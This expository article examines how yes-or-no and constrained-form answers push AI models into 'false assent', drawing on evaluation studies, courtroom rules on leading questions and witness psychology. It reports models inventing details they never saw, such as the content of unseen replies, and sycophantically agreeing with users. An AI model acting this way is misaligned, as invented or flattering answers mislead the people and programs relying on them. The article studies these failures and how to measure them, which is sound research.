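# Forced answer formats and false assent in AI models

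## What a format restriction is and what counts as false assent

A format restriction is an instruction or technical limit on the form of an answer. For example, a person may tell an AI model to reply "yes or no only" or in a single word, or software may make it choose from a fixed list of values. The reason is usually practical, because a program can act on "yes" far more easily than on several paragraphs of prose. But a restricted answer leaves the model little room to correct a false premise, state a doubt or admit that it cannot tell. Lawyers and survey designers have long faced the same problem with witnesses and respondents. Researchers are now studying whether such restrictions lead AI models to affirm things that they would reject, qualify or decline to judge if they could answer freely.

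In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies (say, 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but without the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. In free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 39 of 40 trials because it had not been given the replies. When Usman asked for the answer as a form with a required field for sentiment, GPT-5.5 invented an answer in all 40 trials. It reported, for instance, that opinion was "mixed", and listed themes from replies it had never seen. A person would more likely type "Did most of the replies support the post? Yes or no only." than request a form. Usman did not try that wording, but the difficulty is the same, since either answer is a claim about text that the model does not have.

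### How a model writes, and how a restriction binds it

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The rule for picking tokens can change the text a good deal. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the same model continues "Once upon a time" with a girl in a small village when the software always picks the most likely token, and with rivers running backwards when the draw gives less likely tokens more of a chance.

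A model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer "yes" to a question once and "no" the next time. Each token also depends on the text before it, so a free reply that opens with "Yes" can still add a condition, such as "but only if...". If the model must answer only "yes" or "no", it can't add that condition.

An instruction to answer yes or no is more text for the model to continue from. It makes "yes" and "no" far more probable but leaves every other token possible, so the model may disobey. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, ended every prompt to 106 models with "Reply with only Yes or No." and got a bare yes or no in 88% of replies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in Usman's required fields in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly.

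Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing anything outside a required format. After each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. In JSON, a common text layout of named fields, it might allow only a quotation mark or a closing brace after an opening brace. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the company added this blocking because training alone brought one model to only 93% compliance on a test of complicated forms. With blocking, the model reached 100%. If a field allows only "positive", "negative" and "mixed", the model cannot write "I have not seen the replies" there, however probable those words were.

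The companies that sell this feature allow some exceptions to the required format. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its documentation for developers, a refusal on safety grounds overrides the format, and a reply that hits the length limit may be cut off. Neither exception is meant for a model that simply lacks evidence. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model's attempt to fit the format "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it. The guide also requires developers to make every field mandatory, though they can allow an empty value.

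In commercial use the two kinds of restriction tend to occur together, because Anthropic adds a prompt describing the format whenever a developer turns enforcement on. Measuring the effect of enforcement requires separating them, so *Constrained Decoding* (2026) runs each format once with the format only specified and once with it also enforced. Usman made a similar comparison on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They invented answers in 100% of trials when the prompt merely asked for the format, and in 98 to 100% when the software enforced it. For those models, the instruction alone was enough to produce the invented answers. Enforcement should matter more for a model like Haiku 4.5, which avoided inventing answers by disobeying the format instruction. In both cases, enforcement does nothing to make the answer in the field true, a failure that *The Constraint Tax* (2026)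 labels "wrong answer, valid schema".

### Defining false assent

False assent occurs when a model's restricted answer affirms a claim that the model rejects, qualifies or declines to judge in its free-form answers. This definition does not depend directly on whether the claim is true. A model that freely writes "probably, though the records are poor" and then answers "yes" under restriction has given false assent even if the claim turns out to be true, because the "yes" gives the reader a firmer commitment than the model would have made in its own words.

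How the definition applies depends on the question. "Did Napoleon win the battle of Waterloo?" contains a plainly false claim. The model can honestly answer "no", so the restriction only removes its explanation, and false "yes" answers should be rare. "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?", asked about a mayor whom nobody has accused, is a loaded question because both "yes" and "no" concede that the mayor took bribes. Either answer is false assent if the model would have challenged that assumption when free to answer in its own words. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" asks for a contested opinion. Many models answer such questions by laying out several positions and endorsing none, so a bare "yes" from one of them endorses a position that it would not endorse in a free answer.

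A bare "no" to the question about meat is harder to interpret. Parikh had a coder read a sample of longer replies, and 24 of the 47 that opened with "no" were really refusals or versions of "it depends". A "no" may therefore be the closest a model can get to abstaining in this format, which is why Parikh measured only agreement. Researchers also disagree about which way forced choices push opinions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one team whose models drifted towards random answers under forced choice, another that found stronger cultural leanings without the fixed options, and a third that saw little difference.

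False assent is easy to confuse with an ordinary error, but an ordinary error persists when the format restriction is removed. In Usman's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a public reaction 90% of the time when the field was required and 98% of the time in free prose, so its problem lies somewhere other than the format. GPT-5.5, by contrast, went from 2% in free prose to 100% with the required field. The tone of a single answer doesn't show which kind of error it is. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge even though the models were free to add one, so a missing hedge doesn't prove that the format prevented it.

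Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that it requires a cue from the user, a shift in the model's response towards that cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate doubt. False assent can occur without a cue. Nothing in the form in Usman's experiment hinted that the crowd was pleased or angry, but the model still made up a mood. The two can occur together, as when a user writes "This is safe, right? Yes or no only", and then a tester has to hold the user's wording fixed and change only the format. Studies of sycophancy have not always separated the two. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) took an existing sycophancy test and moved its demand for a concise answer from the user's pushback to the original question. That change alone cut the rate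 at which the model Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer from 54.7% to 42.8%.

Some short answers involve no false assent. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, a flower or a colour, first in one word and then without the limit. "Oak" was the most common tree, with 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones, and "apple" led with 83% and 84%. The limit did change the most common painter, from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso, but both answers are acceptable, and the models affirmed nothing that they would otherwise have denied.

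### The paired test

False assent is a mismatch between two answers from the same model, so measuring it requires asking the model twice. Huang and Zhang (2026) use a good method for this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which studies user pressure. They replay a conversation in which a user disputes the model's answer, replay it again without the disputing line, and count only the difference as the effect of that line. The same method can measure the effect of a format restriction by comparing the model's answers with and without it.

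The tester puts each question to the model freely, several times, and sorts the replies into those that affirm the claim and those that reject it, qualify it or decline to judge. Questions on which the model does not affirm the claim go into a set $S$. For each of these the tester collects several restricted answers and also a second, fresh round of free ones. Write $r_i$ for the share of restricted answers to question $i$ that affirm the claim, $f_i$ for the share of second-round free answers that affirm it, and $n$ for the number of questions in $S$. The rate of false assent is then

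$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\left(r_i - f_i\right)$$

The tester runs a second free round because a question can pass the first by luck. A model that affirms some claim in one free reply out of five will quite often give five replies in a row without affirming it, and the question then wrongly enters $S$. When the model later says "yes" to it under restriction, the format may not be the cause. Huang and Zhang note that even 21 agreeing answers are compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite answer. By the same arithmetic, five agreeing answers are compatible with a 45% chance of the opposite answer.

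Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a tiny effect look large. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyses a benchmark that scores models on tasks with and without added guidance, called a skill. Among cases selected because the unaided runs had mostly succeeded, the skill seemed to lower scores by 16.1 percentage points. On runs not used in the selection, the loss was 0.5 points, with zero well inside the margin of error. Among cases selected for an apparent loss, correcting for regression to the mean reduced the loss from 56.2 points to 9.9, which was still distinguishable from zero.

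To illustrate the sum with invented figures, suppose a tester asks a model about 30 plainly false claims and 40 contested opinions, five times each, with no format restriction. The model affirms 10 of the opinions at least once and never affirms any of the other items, so 60 questions enter $S$. The model then answers each of these five times in the restricted format and five more times freely.

| Invented figures | Questions in $S$ | "Yes" under restriction | Affirmed in second free round | False assent |
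|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly false claims | 30 | 9 of 150 (6%) | 3 of 150 (2%) | 4 points |
| Contested opinions | 30 | 81 of 150 (54%) | 21 of 150 (14%) | 40 points |
| Together | 60 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 24 of 300 (8%) | 22 points |

Without the second round, the tester would have reported 30%. The corrected figure of 22 points is still a poor summary because it describes neither kind of question. Loaded questions would need a separate count, in which both "yes" and "no" count as false assent.

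The result can also depend on who reads the free replies and how disobedient replies are counted. A language model used as a judge may share the weakness under study, so Parikh avoided model judges. Usman used one for the free prose and checked it against a second, which agreed in 93% of cases. Parikh keeps disobedient replies in the total as "not affirming", while Huang and Zhang drop invalid replies and check how much the omission could affect the result. For Haiku 4.5 on Usman's forms, Parikh's rule would give a rate of zero and dropping the replies would leave nothing to count, so a tester should report the share of disobedient replies alongside the rate.

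A high rate also does not prove that a format pulls towards "yes". A model that picked "yes" or "no" at random under a restriction would affirm half of the claims it freely rejects. The test should therefore also include claims that the model freely affirms, and count how often it says "no" to them under the restriction. Formats can move answers towards "no" as well. When *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked whether one business model was better than another, gpt-4o-mini said "No" almost every time in yes-or-no form but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and as a probability. *ClinEdge* (2026), a medical benchmark, gave seven models the same six cases as multiple choice and as free response. Sixteen of the 42 verdicts changed, ten from fail to pass when the model could write freely and six from pass to fail. However, each comparison used only one verdict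 per format, and without a repeat in the same format we cannot tell how many of the sixteen would have changed anyway.

### The working parts of a restriction

A "yes or no only" restriction changes several conditions at once, and the paired test measures their combined effect. The model cannot abstain, and a tester can check the effect of this by adding an option such as "cannot be determined" and changing nothing else. The model also cannot reason before answering, unless it does hidden thinking. Anthropic's enforcement, for example, constrains only the final answer and not the thinking before it. A model may also have a response bias, which is a tendency to favor one word whatever the question. Huang and Zhang test for this by asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, since a consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two.

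The wording of the question may also affect the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared five phrasings, from a neutral choice between "Valid" and "Void" to questions beginning "don't you agree". In a form, the wording includes the name of the field. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a model writes the field's name before its value, so the name is part of the text the model uses to generate the value. Given the same evidence, a model could fill in a field called "confirmed fraud" differently from one called "fraud status".

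## Courtroom rules on leading questions and yes-or-no answers

A form field called "confirmed fraud" suggests the answer its designer expects. Lawyers call a question that does this a leading question. "The car was blue, wasn't it?" is leading, and "What colour was the car?" is not. Common-law courts, including those in England, the United States and Australia, have long limited who may ask a witness leading questions. They deal separately with a lawyer's demand for a bare "yes" or "no".

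A yes-or-no question can also be leading, but "Was the car blue?" doesn't clearly push the witness towards either answer, even though it mentions a colour. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the federal appeals courts have directly decided whether every closed question of this kind is leading, according to the National Association of Attorneys General article *Is a Closed Ended Question Inherently a Leading Question*. Similarly, telling an AI model to answer "yes or no only" restricts its answer without necessarily suggesting one.

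### Who may ask leading questions

At a trial, the lawyer who calls a witness questions them first, in direct examination, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them. In US federal courts, Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs both stages. Under paragraph (a), the judge should exercise "reasonable control over the mode and order of examining witnesses" to make questioning effective for finding the truth, avoid wasting time and protect witnesses from harassment or undue embarrassment. Under paragraph (c), lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". The judge should ordinarily allow them on cross-examination, and also when a party calls a hostile witness, an opponent or someone identified with an opponent. This wording dates from 2011, and the amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress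 in April concerns only the hearsay definitions in Rule 801.

A witness usually wants to help the side that called them. If that side's lawyer could ask "You saw him take the money, didn't you?", the witness could simply agree, and the jury would hear the lawyer's account as the witness's testimony. A witness called by the other side has more reason to resist a lawyer's suggestions, and the cross-examiner needs pointed questions to test a story the witness doesn't want examined.

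The committee that drafted the rule cared more about the witness's attitude than the stage of the trial. Its notes, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence Rule 611* (2010), explain that the word "ordinarily" lets a judge forbid leading questions when a cross-examination is one "in form only", as when one side calls its opponent as a witness and the opponent's own lawyer then cross-examines a friendly client. On direct examination, the notes allow a lawyer to lead a witness who is unwilling, a child, an adult with communication problems or someone who can no longer remember, and to lead any witness through undisputed preliminary matters. England's ban on leading one's own witness is similarly limited to questions about "what is in dispute", according to a note in *Evidence of a witness in person*, part of the Criminal Procedure Rules.

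By this reasoning, leading questions are riskier with a sycophantic AI model than with a hostile witness, because the model resembles a friendly witness who accepts counsel's suggestions, and no opposing lawyer is there to object. But the rule is a fairly weak protection even in court. Its drafters noted that appeals courts almost never overturn a result because of improper leading questions, so a great deal depends on the trial judge.

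### Objections to the form of a question

A lawyer who thinks an opponent's question is unfair can object before the witness answers. The judge then allows the question or makes the opponent rephrase or drop it. Rule 611 doesn't list objections, because its drafters considered detailed rules "neither desirable nor feasible". Lawyers nevertheless have settled names for the common objections, several of which apply to questions that a witness can't answer accurately in one word.

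A compound question combines two questions into one. CRICO's *SPS Batter Up*, advice to doctors from a malpractice insurer linked to Harvard, gives the example "Your diagnosis was uncertain, and you had only just met the patient, correct?" A doctor who had just met the patient but was sure of the diagnosis can't answer accurately in one word, because saying "yes" would concede the uncertainty and saying "no" would seem to deny that the patient was new.

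Lawyers object that a question "assumes facts not in evidence" when it takes for granted something that no witness or document has established. Suppose a lawyer asks "Was the driver still on the phone when he ran the red light?" and nobody has testified that the light was red. Both "yes" and "no" accept that it was, so this is a loaded question like the one about the mayor's bribes. But the objection depends on the trial record, so it can apply even if the assumption is true. The lawyer can fix the problem by first calling a witness who saw the light.

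An argumentative question, such as "Do you really expect the jury to believe that?", invites the witness to debate the lawyer's view of the case instead of asking for a fact. If the witness answers only "no", it sounds like a confession of lying, while "yes" adds nothing to the evidence.

A question is misleading if an accurate answer would leave a false impression. A witness may have testified that the man who ran away "might have been" the defendant. If the lawyer then asks "And when you recognised the defendant, he was running?", a bare "yes" would make it seem that the witness had identified the defendant. A question's grammar can also make the answer ambiguous. CRICO's example is "You did not diagnose a fracture, right?", to which "yes" might mean that the doctor did or did not diagnose a fracture.

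A lawyer can object "asked and answered" to stop opposing counsel from repeating a question in the hope of a different reply. If a witness has already said twice that there was no knife, asking a third time, "But you did see a knife, didn't you?" mostly adds pressure. A witness who may speak freely can reply, "As I said before, no," but one limited to a single word can only repeat the denial or give in.

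### When a judge may insist on "yes or no"

Judges sometimes restrict free answers in court, partly because they can do real damage. In a Maryland murder trial, a defence lawyer asked a detective whether the suspect had been "forthcoming" in an interview. The detective replied that he didn't think the suspect had told the truth. The trial judge let the answer stand, and the jury convicted. The state's appeals court reversed the conviction in January 2026. Raker (2026) explained in *Davenport v. State of Maryland* that the lawyer had asked about the suspect's willingness to talk and was entitled to an answer to that question. A plain "no" would have avoided the problem, but the detective gave an opinion on the suspect's honesty, which was for the jury to judge.

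Cross-examiners also restrict answers for tactical reasons. A training course for forensic scientists from the US National Institute of Justice describes the aim as keeping the witness "on a short leash" by asking questions that leave no opening to expand or explain. If the witness tries to explain anyway, the judge is likely to say "just answer the question".

Judges have some freedom to order a witness to answer "yes" or "no". In *United States v. Delorme* (2011), a man on trial over a murder-for-hire plot gave answers that wandered off the subject, went beyond the question or were themselves questions. The trial judge told him to answer a number of the prosecutor's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no violation of his right to testify, because all the questions he complained about could be answered that way and his own lawyer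 could have brought out further details afterwards. The court marked the decision as unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent.

In *McGuire v. Baird*, a California malpractice case, the judge went too far in requiring a yes-or-no answer. A patient had sued her doctor over the treatment of an infected thumb, and her lawyer called another physician, Arthur Stevenson, as an expert. The lawyer spent more than half a day reading out a hypothetical question that described the whole treatment and ended by asking whether the doctor had used the skill and care usual among physicians in the area. At the defence's insistence, the judge ordered Stevenson to answer "yes" or "no". According to Curtis (1937), Stevenson understood "yes" to mean approving everything the doctor had done and "no" to mean condemning all of it. He could not honestly do either, but he answered "yes".

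Stevenson's answer has the same structure as false assent in an AI model, because he affirmed a claim while his answers were restricted and qualified it later in the trial, when he could speak more freely. The California Supreme Court held that the order was an error that had harmed the patient's case, and it reversed the judgment. The opinion contains little argument about when such orders are wrong because the defence had by then practically conceded the error.

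The two decisions are compatible. The defendant in the murder-for-hire case was allowed three answers, which the appeals court thought fitted the questions. Neither of Stevenson's two permitted answers fitted the question he was asked. Adding "I don't know" would not have helped him, because he knew what he thought of the treatment. He needed a way to tell the court that the question had no accurate one-word answer.

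Some judges let witnesses say that they can't answer yes or no. In *Give the Witness Some Elbow Room*, Kenneth Berman (2020) urges trial judges to let witnesses explain their answers. Gregg Costa, a federal appeals judge commenting on the article, describes a colleague who offers reluctant witnesses the choice of "yes", "no" or "I can't answer yes or no". If a witness picks the third, the lawyer must either change the question or let the witness explain. For an AI model, "I don't know" and "I can't answer yes or no" would both be escape options, meaning permitted answers that let the model abstain within the format. A model needs the first when it lacks information, such as when it is asked about replies to a post and hasn't seen them. It needs the second when the question assumes something false, such as a question about bribes that nobody took.

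A witness can also ask to explain an answer without being invited to. Nolo's *Handling Cross-Examination*, a guide for the public, suggests telling the judge that an accurate answer requires an explanation. In another malpractice case before the California Supreme Court, a lawyer asked a doctor whether suspected appendicitis called for a blood count. The doctor replied, "I cannot answer that yes or no; but I can answer it", and went on to explain. The patient's side later argued that this testimony showed the test was standard practice. The court found no support for that in what the doctor had said, though a bare "yes" could have made the argument much stronger.

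More often, a witness gives the required word and then adds to it. The cross-examiner may respond with a motion to strike, which asks the judge to tell the jury to ignore the addition. Berman's example is an expert who has valued a five-bedroom house. The opposing lawyer asks whether the expert's comparison left out a five-bedroom house around the corner that sold recently for much less. The expert says yes, because that house was too different to be a fair comparison. If the judge strikes everything after "yes", the jury may conclude that the expert left the house out to inflate the value. The "yes" accurately answers the lawyer's question, but the jury will probably take it as an answer to a more damaging question that the lawyer never asked.

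Costa largely agrees, but points out that many witnesses don't begin with "yes". The expert might say "Well, I'm only supposed to consider comparable sales", which leaves it unclear whether the house was in the comparison. After several such replies, an order to answer yes or no can be a reasonable remedy. Costa wants witnesses to answer directly first and then explain briefly. An AI model can do this only if the required format has room for the explanation.

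Courts vary in how they treat what witnesses add to their answers. In a North Carolina case that Berman cites, a defence lawyer asked a doctor whether she had ever asked the victim if the victim was telling the truth. The doctor said she had not specifically asked, and added that she felt she was hearing the truth. A similar opinion on honesty undid the Maryland conviction, but the appeals court let this one stand because the lawyer's question had invited it. In California, a judge must strike an unresponsive answer when a party asks, though an addition to a responsive answer may stay if it is relevant. Federal appeals courts have upheld both a judge who demanded answers without explanation and a judge who refused to strike an explanation. They overturn such choices only when a judge has abused their discretion, so neither ruling shows which practice produces more accurate testimony.

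### Redirect examination

After cross-examination, the lawyer who called the witness may ask further questions about what came up. Lawyers call this redirect examination, and it is the usual answer to the complaint that a bare "yes" misleads. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a witness admits on cross-examination to missing a critical meeting, starts to explain why and is cut off. On redirect, the witness's own lawyer reminds the jury of the interruption and asks the witness to finish the explanation. The cross-examiner may then look worse than if they had let the witness explain.

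Redirect has several weaknesses. The lawyer has to remember to raise the point, and the explanation may come hours after the answer. Berman argues that by then jurors have begun to interpret other evidence in light of the bare "yes", and the explanation can sound like an excuse. He cites the drafters of a separate rule on written evidence, who warned that "repair work" is inadequate when it comes too late. Costa is less worried, since jurors may not disregard an explanation that a judge has struck. Both rely on courtroom experience, and neither offers a measurement of how jurors respond. In Stevenson's case, however, the explanation came out later, and the California court still found that the forced answer had harmed the patient.

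The delay is a greater problem when a program receives the answer. If software blocks a payment as soon as a model returns "yes" to "Is this fraud?", a later explanation comes after the harm. A person in a chat could ask the model why it said "yes", but has little reason to unless they suspect the answer is incomplete.

### Bronston and the duty to ask precisely

*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerns a witness who replied to a lawyer's question with a true statement that did not answer it. Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had sought protection from its creditors, and in 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months, and the lawyer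 did not follow up. The reply was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that the perjury law covers a witness who states something he does not believe to be true, and Bronston had only implied something false. In ordinary conversation a listener might reasonably have taken his answer as a denial, but in a formal examination the lawyer had a duty to notice that it did not match the question. Although one more question would have been enough here, Burger made the questioner responsible for continuing to ask until the witness addressed the exact point.

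The government argued that answers like Bronston's are especially likely to mislead, because a listener assumes that a witness has some reason for mentioning the company. Burger replied that a lawyer who notices that the answer doesn't match the question has every reason to keep asking. He contrasted this with an example from the trial judge, in which a man who entered a store 50 times in a day says that he entered it five times. That answer fits the question, so the questioner gets no warning. Burger also doubted that it was technically true, since the truth of an answer depends on the question.

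The case supports format restrictions in one respect. If the lawyer had asked "Have you personally ever had an account in a Swiss bank?" and insisted on a yes or no, Bronston would have had to reveal the Geneva account or lie outright. A restriction can stop a knowledgeable witness from evading a precise question, but it also removes the kind of mismatch between question and answer that should have alerted the lawyer. When a model answers "yes" to a loaded question, the answer fits the format and gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

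Burger also assumes a trained examiner who listens closely and has time for another question. Many people who use AI models lack that training, and a program that reads one field from a form does not examine the answer. The duty to ask precisely would have to fall on whoever designed the question.

### Witnesses who agree too easily

Judges restrict the questions put to witnesses who cannot cope with a skilled questioner. Australian law gives judges a broad duty of this kind. Under section 41 of the Evidence Act 1995, reproduced in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Cross-examination*, the court "must disallow" a cross-examination question that it considers misleading, confusing, unduly harassing, oppressive or repetitive, or belittling in tone, or else tell the witness that they need not answer it. The earlier version of the section left this to the judge's discretion. *Section 41 of the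 Evidence Act 1995* (O'Connor, 2009) explains that since January 2009 the court has had to act even if no lawyer objects.

According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Cross-examination of witnesses*, a section other than section 41 permits leading questions in cross-examination but lets the court disallow one after weighing a list of factors. Section 41 does not ban questions merely because they are leading.

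English courts have focused more directly on the danger that a witness will simply agree. In cross-examination, an English advocate normally "puts the case" by stating the client's version of events and inviting the witness to comment. Advocates often do this with tag questions, which are statements that end with a phrase such as "didn't you?" or "isn't it?". A 2015 practice direction let judges restrict this where a young or vulnerable witness might misunderstand, become distressed or end up "acquiescing to leading questions", as quoted in Crimejottings' *How distressed vulnerable witness should be handled* (2019). The 2015 directions have since lapsed except for a few parts, which do not include this one, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary of New Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023).

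The Criminal Procedure Rules are another basis for the judge's power to control the questions. Under *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2015* (2015), when a witness needs special arrangements for questioning, the court must hear from the parties and set ground rules. These may cover the manner and length of questioning and, if necessary, which questions the lawyers may ask, and may release a lawyer from the duty to put the whole case to the witness. The Advocate's Gateway, which publishes guidance for lawyers, recommends agreeing on ground rules in advance so that the judge has less need to interrupt.

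Two Court of Appeal judgments from 2011, both published by the National Archives, show how this worked in practice. In *R v Wills*, a defence lawyer reported that he had followed the judge's direction and not challenged the young complainants. He had asked them short, open questions that were not "tagged" with a comment to prompt an answer. The other judgment quotes a trial judge telling counsel to ask a very young child only questions to which he wanted "actual answers". The judge would tell the jury that a written statement already set out the nature of the defence. Counsel could therefore get information from the child without also using the replies to argue the case.

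A year earlier, the same court had considered a case in which a girl contradicted her original allegations after the cross-examiner put direct suggestions to her and indicated the answers sought. According to the case summary *R v (1) W (2) M* (2010) from the LCCSA, an association of London defence solicitors, the jury could conclude that she was not really agreeing with the suggestions "in any meaningful way". The ruling accepted that a witness can say "yes" to a suggestion without meaning it, but it did not require juries to discount every such answer.

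In the United States, the drafters of Rule 611 named children among the witnesses whom a lawyer may lead on direct examination, because some children say very little without prompting. English judges, by contrast, restrict leading questions to children on cross-examination because some children agree too readily. The same child can do both, and psychologists have studied children's readiness to agree in experiments on cross-examination. Researchers have also begun to test AI models with tag questions, such as the title of Parikh's study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*

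### The witness and the model

When a witness gives a misleading one-word answer, several other people in the courtroom might correct it, but when a model does so in a private chat, usually only the person who asked the question is there to notice.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who supplies it in court | What a model with a lone questioner has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to a question's form | Stops a compound, loaded or repeated question before the answer | The questioner's opponent objects and the judge rules | Its own reply, if the format leaves room to challenge the question |
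| Control under Rule 611 or section 41 | Blocks a misleading question or gives the witness room to explain | The judge | Instructions that a developer wrote in advance |
| "I don't know" or "I can't answer yes or no" | Lets the witness abstain | The judge | An escape option, if the questioner included one |
| Redirect examination | Brings out the explanation later | The lawyer who called the witness | A follow-up question, if the user thinks of one |
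| Further cross-examination | Exposes an evasive answer | The opposing lawyer | The same user, who may see nothing wrong with a bare "yes" |
| Ground rules for vulnerable witnesses | Limit suggestive questions before questioning starts | The judge, after hearing from the parties | The choices of whoever designed the prompt or form |

The comparison fails in important ways because a model takes no oath and faces no penalty for perjury. Rule 603 requires a human witness to promise to tell the truth in a form that impresses that duty on the witness's conscience, and under the law in Bronston's case, perjury could bring up to five years in prison. Any pressure on a model to answer truthfully has to come from its training and instructions. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Burger did not regard perjury prosecutions as the main protection against bad testimony. English courts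 also hear some witnesses without an oath, including children under 14, and the judge can still control how lawyers question them.

A model also has no memory of the event. Under Rule 602, an ordinary witness may testify only about what they personally know. Someone who had never read the replies to a social-media post could not testify about their contents, but GPT-5.5 described replies it had not read whenever Usman's form required it. A leading question can't distort a model's memory of an accident it never saw, but an earlier "yes" stays in the conversation and can affect later answers.

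Expert witnesses are a closer match for models, since Rule 602's requirement of personal knowledge does not apply to their expert testimony. Stevenson had not watched the doctor treat the thumb, so he answered from his medical knowledge and the facts in the lawyer's question, much as a model answers from its training and the prompt. He could not express a mixed judgment in one word, and a model can face the same difficulty.

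A model is easier to test than a witness in one respect, because the paired test can put each version of the question to it in a fresh conversation. The court could not erase Stevenson's memory of the trial and question him again without the judge's order, so it had to infer the order's effect from what he said later.

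## Experiments on witnesses and survey respondents

Psychologists, unlike courts, can show many people the same event and ask each group a different version of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the question is the likely cause. Some experiments change only the wording, while others change the permitted answers or let people decline to answer, so their results help separate the effects of each.

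Restricted questions are common in real interviews. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes–no questions concerning actions* cites a review in which 64% of the questions that child protection workers put to young children were yes-or-no questions. It also cites a study of police interviews in which about 40% of the questions to children aged four to seven were closed, meaning they offered a limited set of answers.

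### Suggestive wording

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) reports the best-known experiment on leading questions. Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and then answered questions, including "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Nine students got this wording, and the others got "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted" in place of "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

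The students could write any number, so the experiment tests suggestive wording without a restricted answer. They also had very little idea of the true speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour, and the average estimate for each fell between 36 and 40. The verb may have affected the estimates as much as it did because the students could barely judge the speed from the films.

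Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 mph might choose the higher number after reading "smashed", or the word might change how the student remembered the crash. To test these explanations, they showed another film to 150 students. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, fifty answered the "hit" question and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, everyone ticked "yes" or "no" to "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group ticked "yes", compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

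The gap between "smashed" and "hit" is 18 percentage points, but with fifty people in each group the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points to 34. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the verb had become part of the students' memory of the accident. Some students may instead have remembered the word "smashed" and reasoned that a smash usually breaks glass. In the third group, six of the fifty students (12%) reported glass even though they had not been given a suggestive verb. The form had no box for "I don't remember", so we can't tell how many of those six believed they had seen glass and how many were guessing.

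Changing even one word of a question can affect the answers. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment with Guido Zanni in which 100 students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and answered 22 questions. Six of these were critical, three about things in the film and three about things that were not. Half the students read "Did you see a broken headlight?" and half read "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that there was one. Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing things that weren't in the film and less likely to answer "I don't know". A built-in assumption can therefore discourage people from abstaining even when they are free to do so.

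### Yes-or-no questions that have no answer

Children will often answer a question that makes no sense. In 1980 Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds four such questions, including "Is red heavier than yellow?" and one about which of two flies crawling up a wall got to the top first. London, Hall and Lytle (2017) report in *Does It Help, Hurt, or Something Else?* that the younger children answered 87.5% of the time and the older ones every time. Children might try to answer anything an adult asks, so this doesn't show that the form of the question was responsible.

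In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, Waterman and colleagues (2000) directly tested the effect of question format by asking children aged five to eight sensible and nonsensical questions, in both yes-or-no and open form. The children tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes-or-no questions but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones. Three weeks later, the same children were nearly always right when asked which questions were sensible and which were silly.

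This is probably the closest human parallel to false assent in a model, because the children gave ordinary answers to questions they could recognise as silly when asked. However, not all of those answers were mistakes. "No" is a defensible reply to "Is red heavier than yellow?", and a child may have used it to reject the whole idea, as some of the models in Parikh's study did.

A question that makes sense but can't be answered from the available information avoids this difficulty. For *Interviewing children and adults* (2001), Waterman, Blades and Spencer told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and 23 adults, then asked about things the stories did and did not mention. Everyone did almost perfectly on the answerable questions, whatever their form. When an unanswerable question began with a word like "what" or "who", most children and adults correctly said that they didn't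 know. When it called for a yes or no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults picked one, though the adult figure is rough because the group was so small. The form of the question led some people to guess even though they could have said "I don't know".

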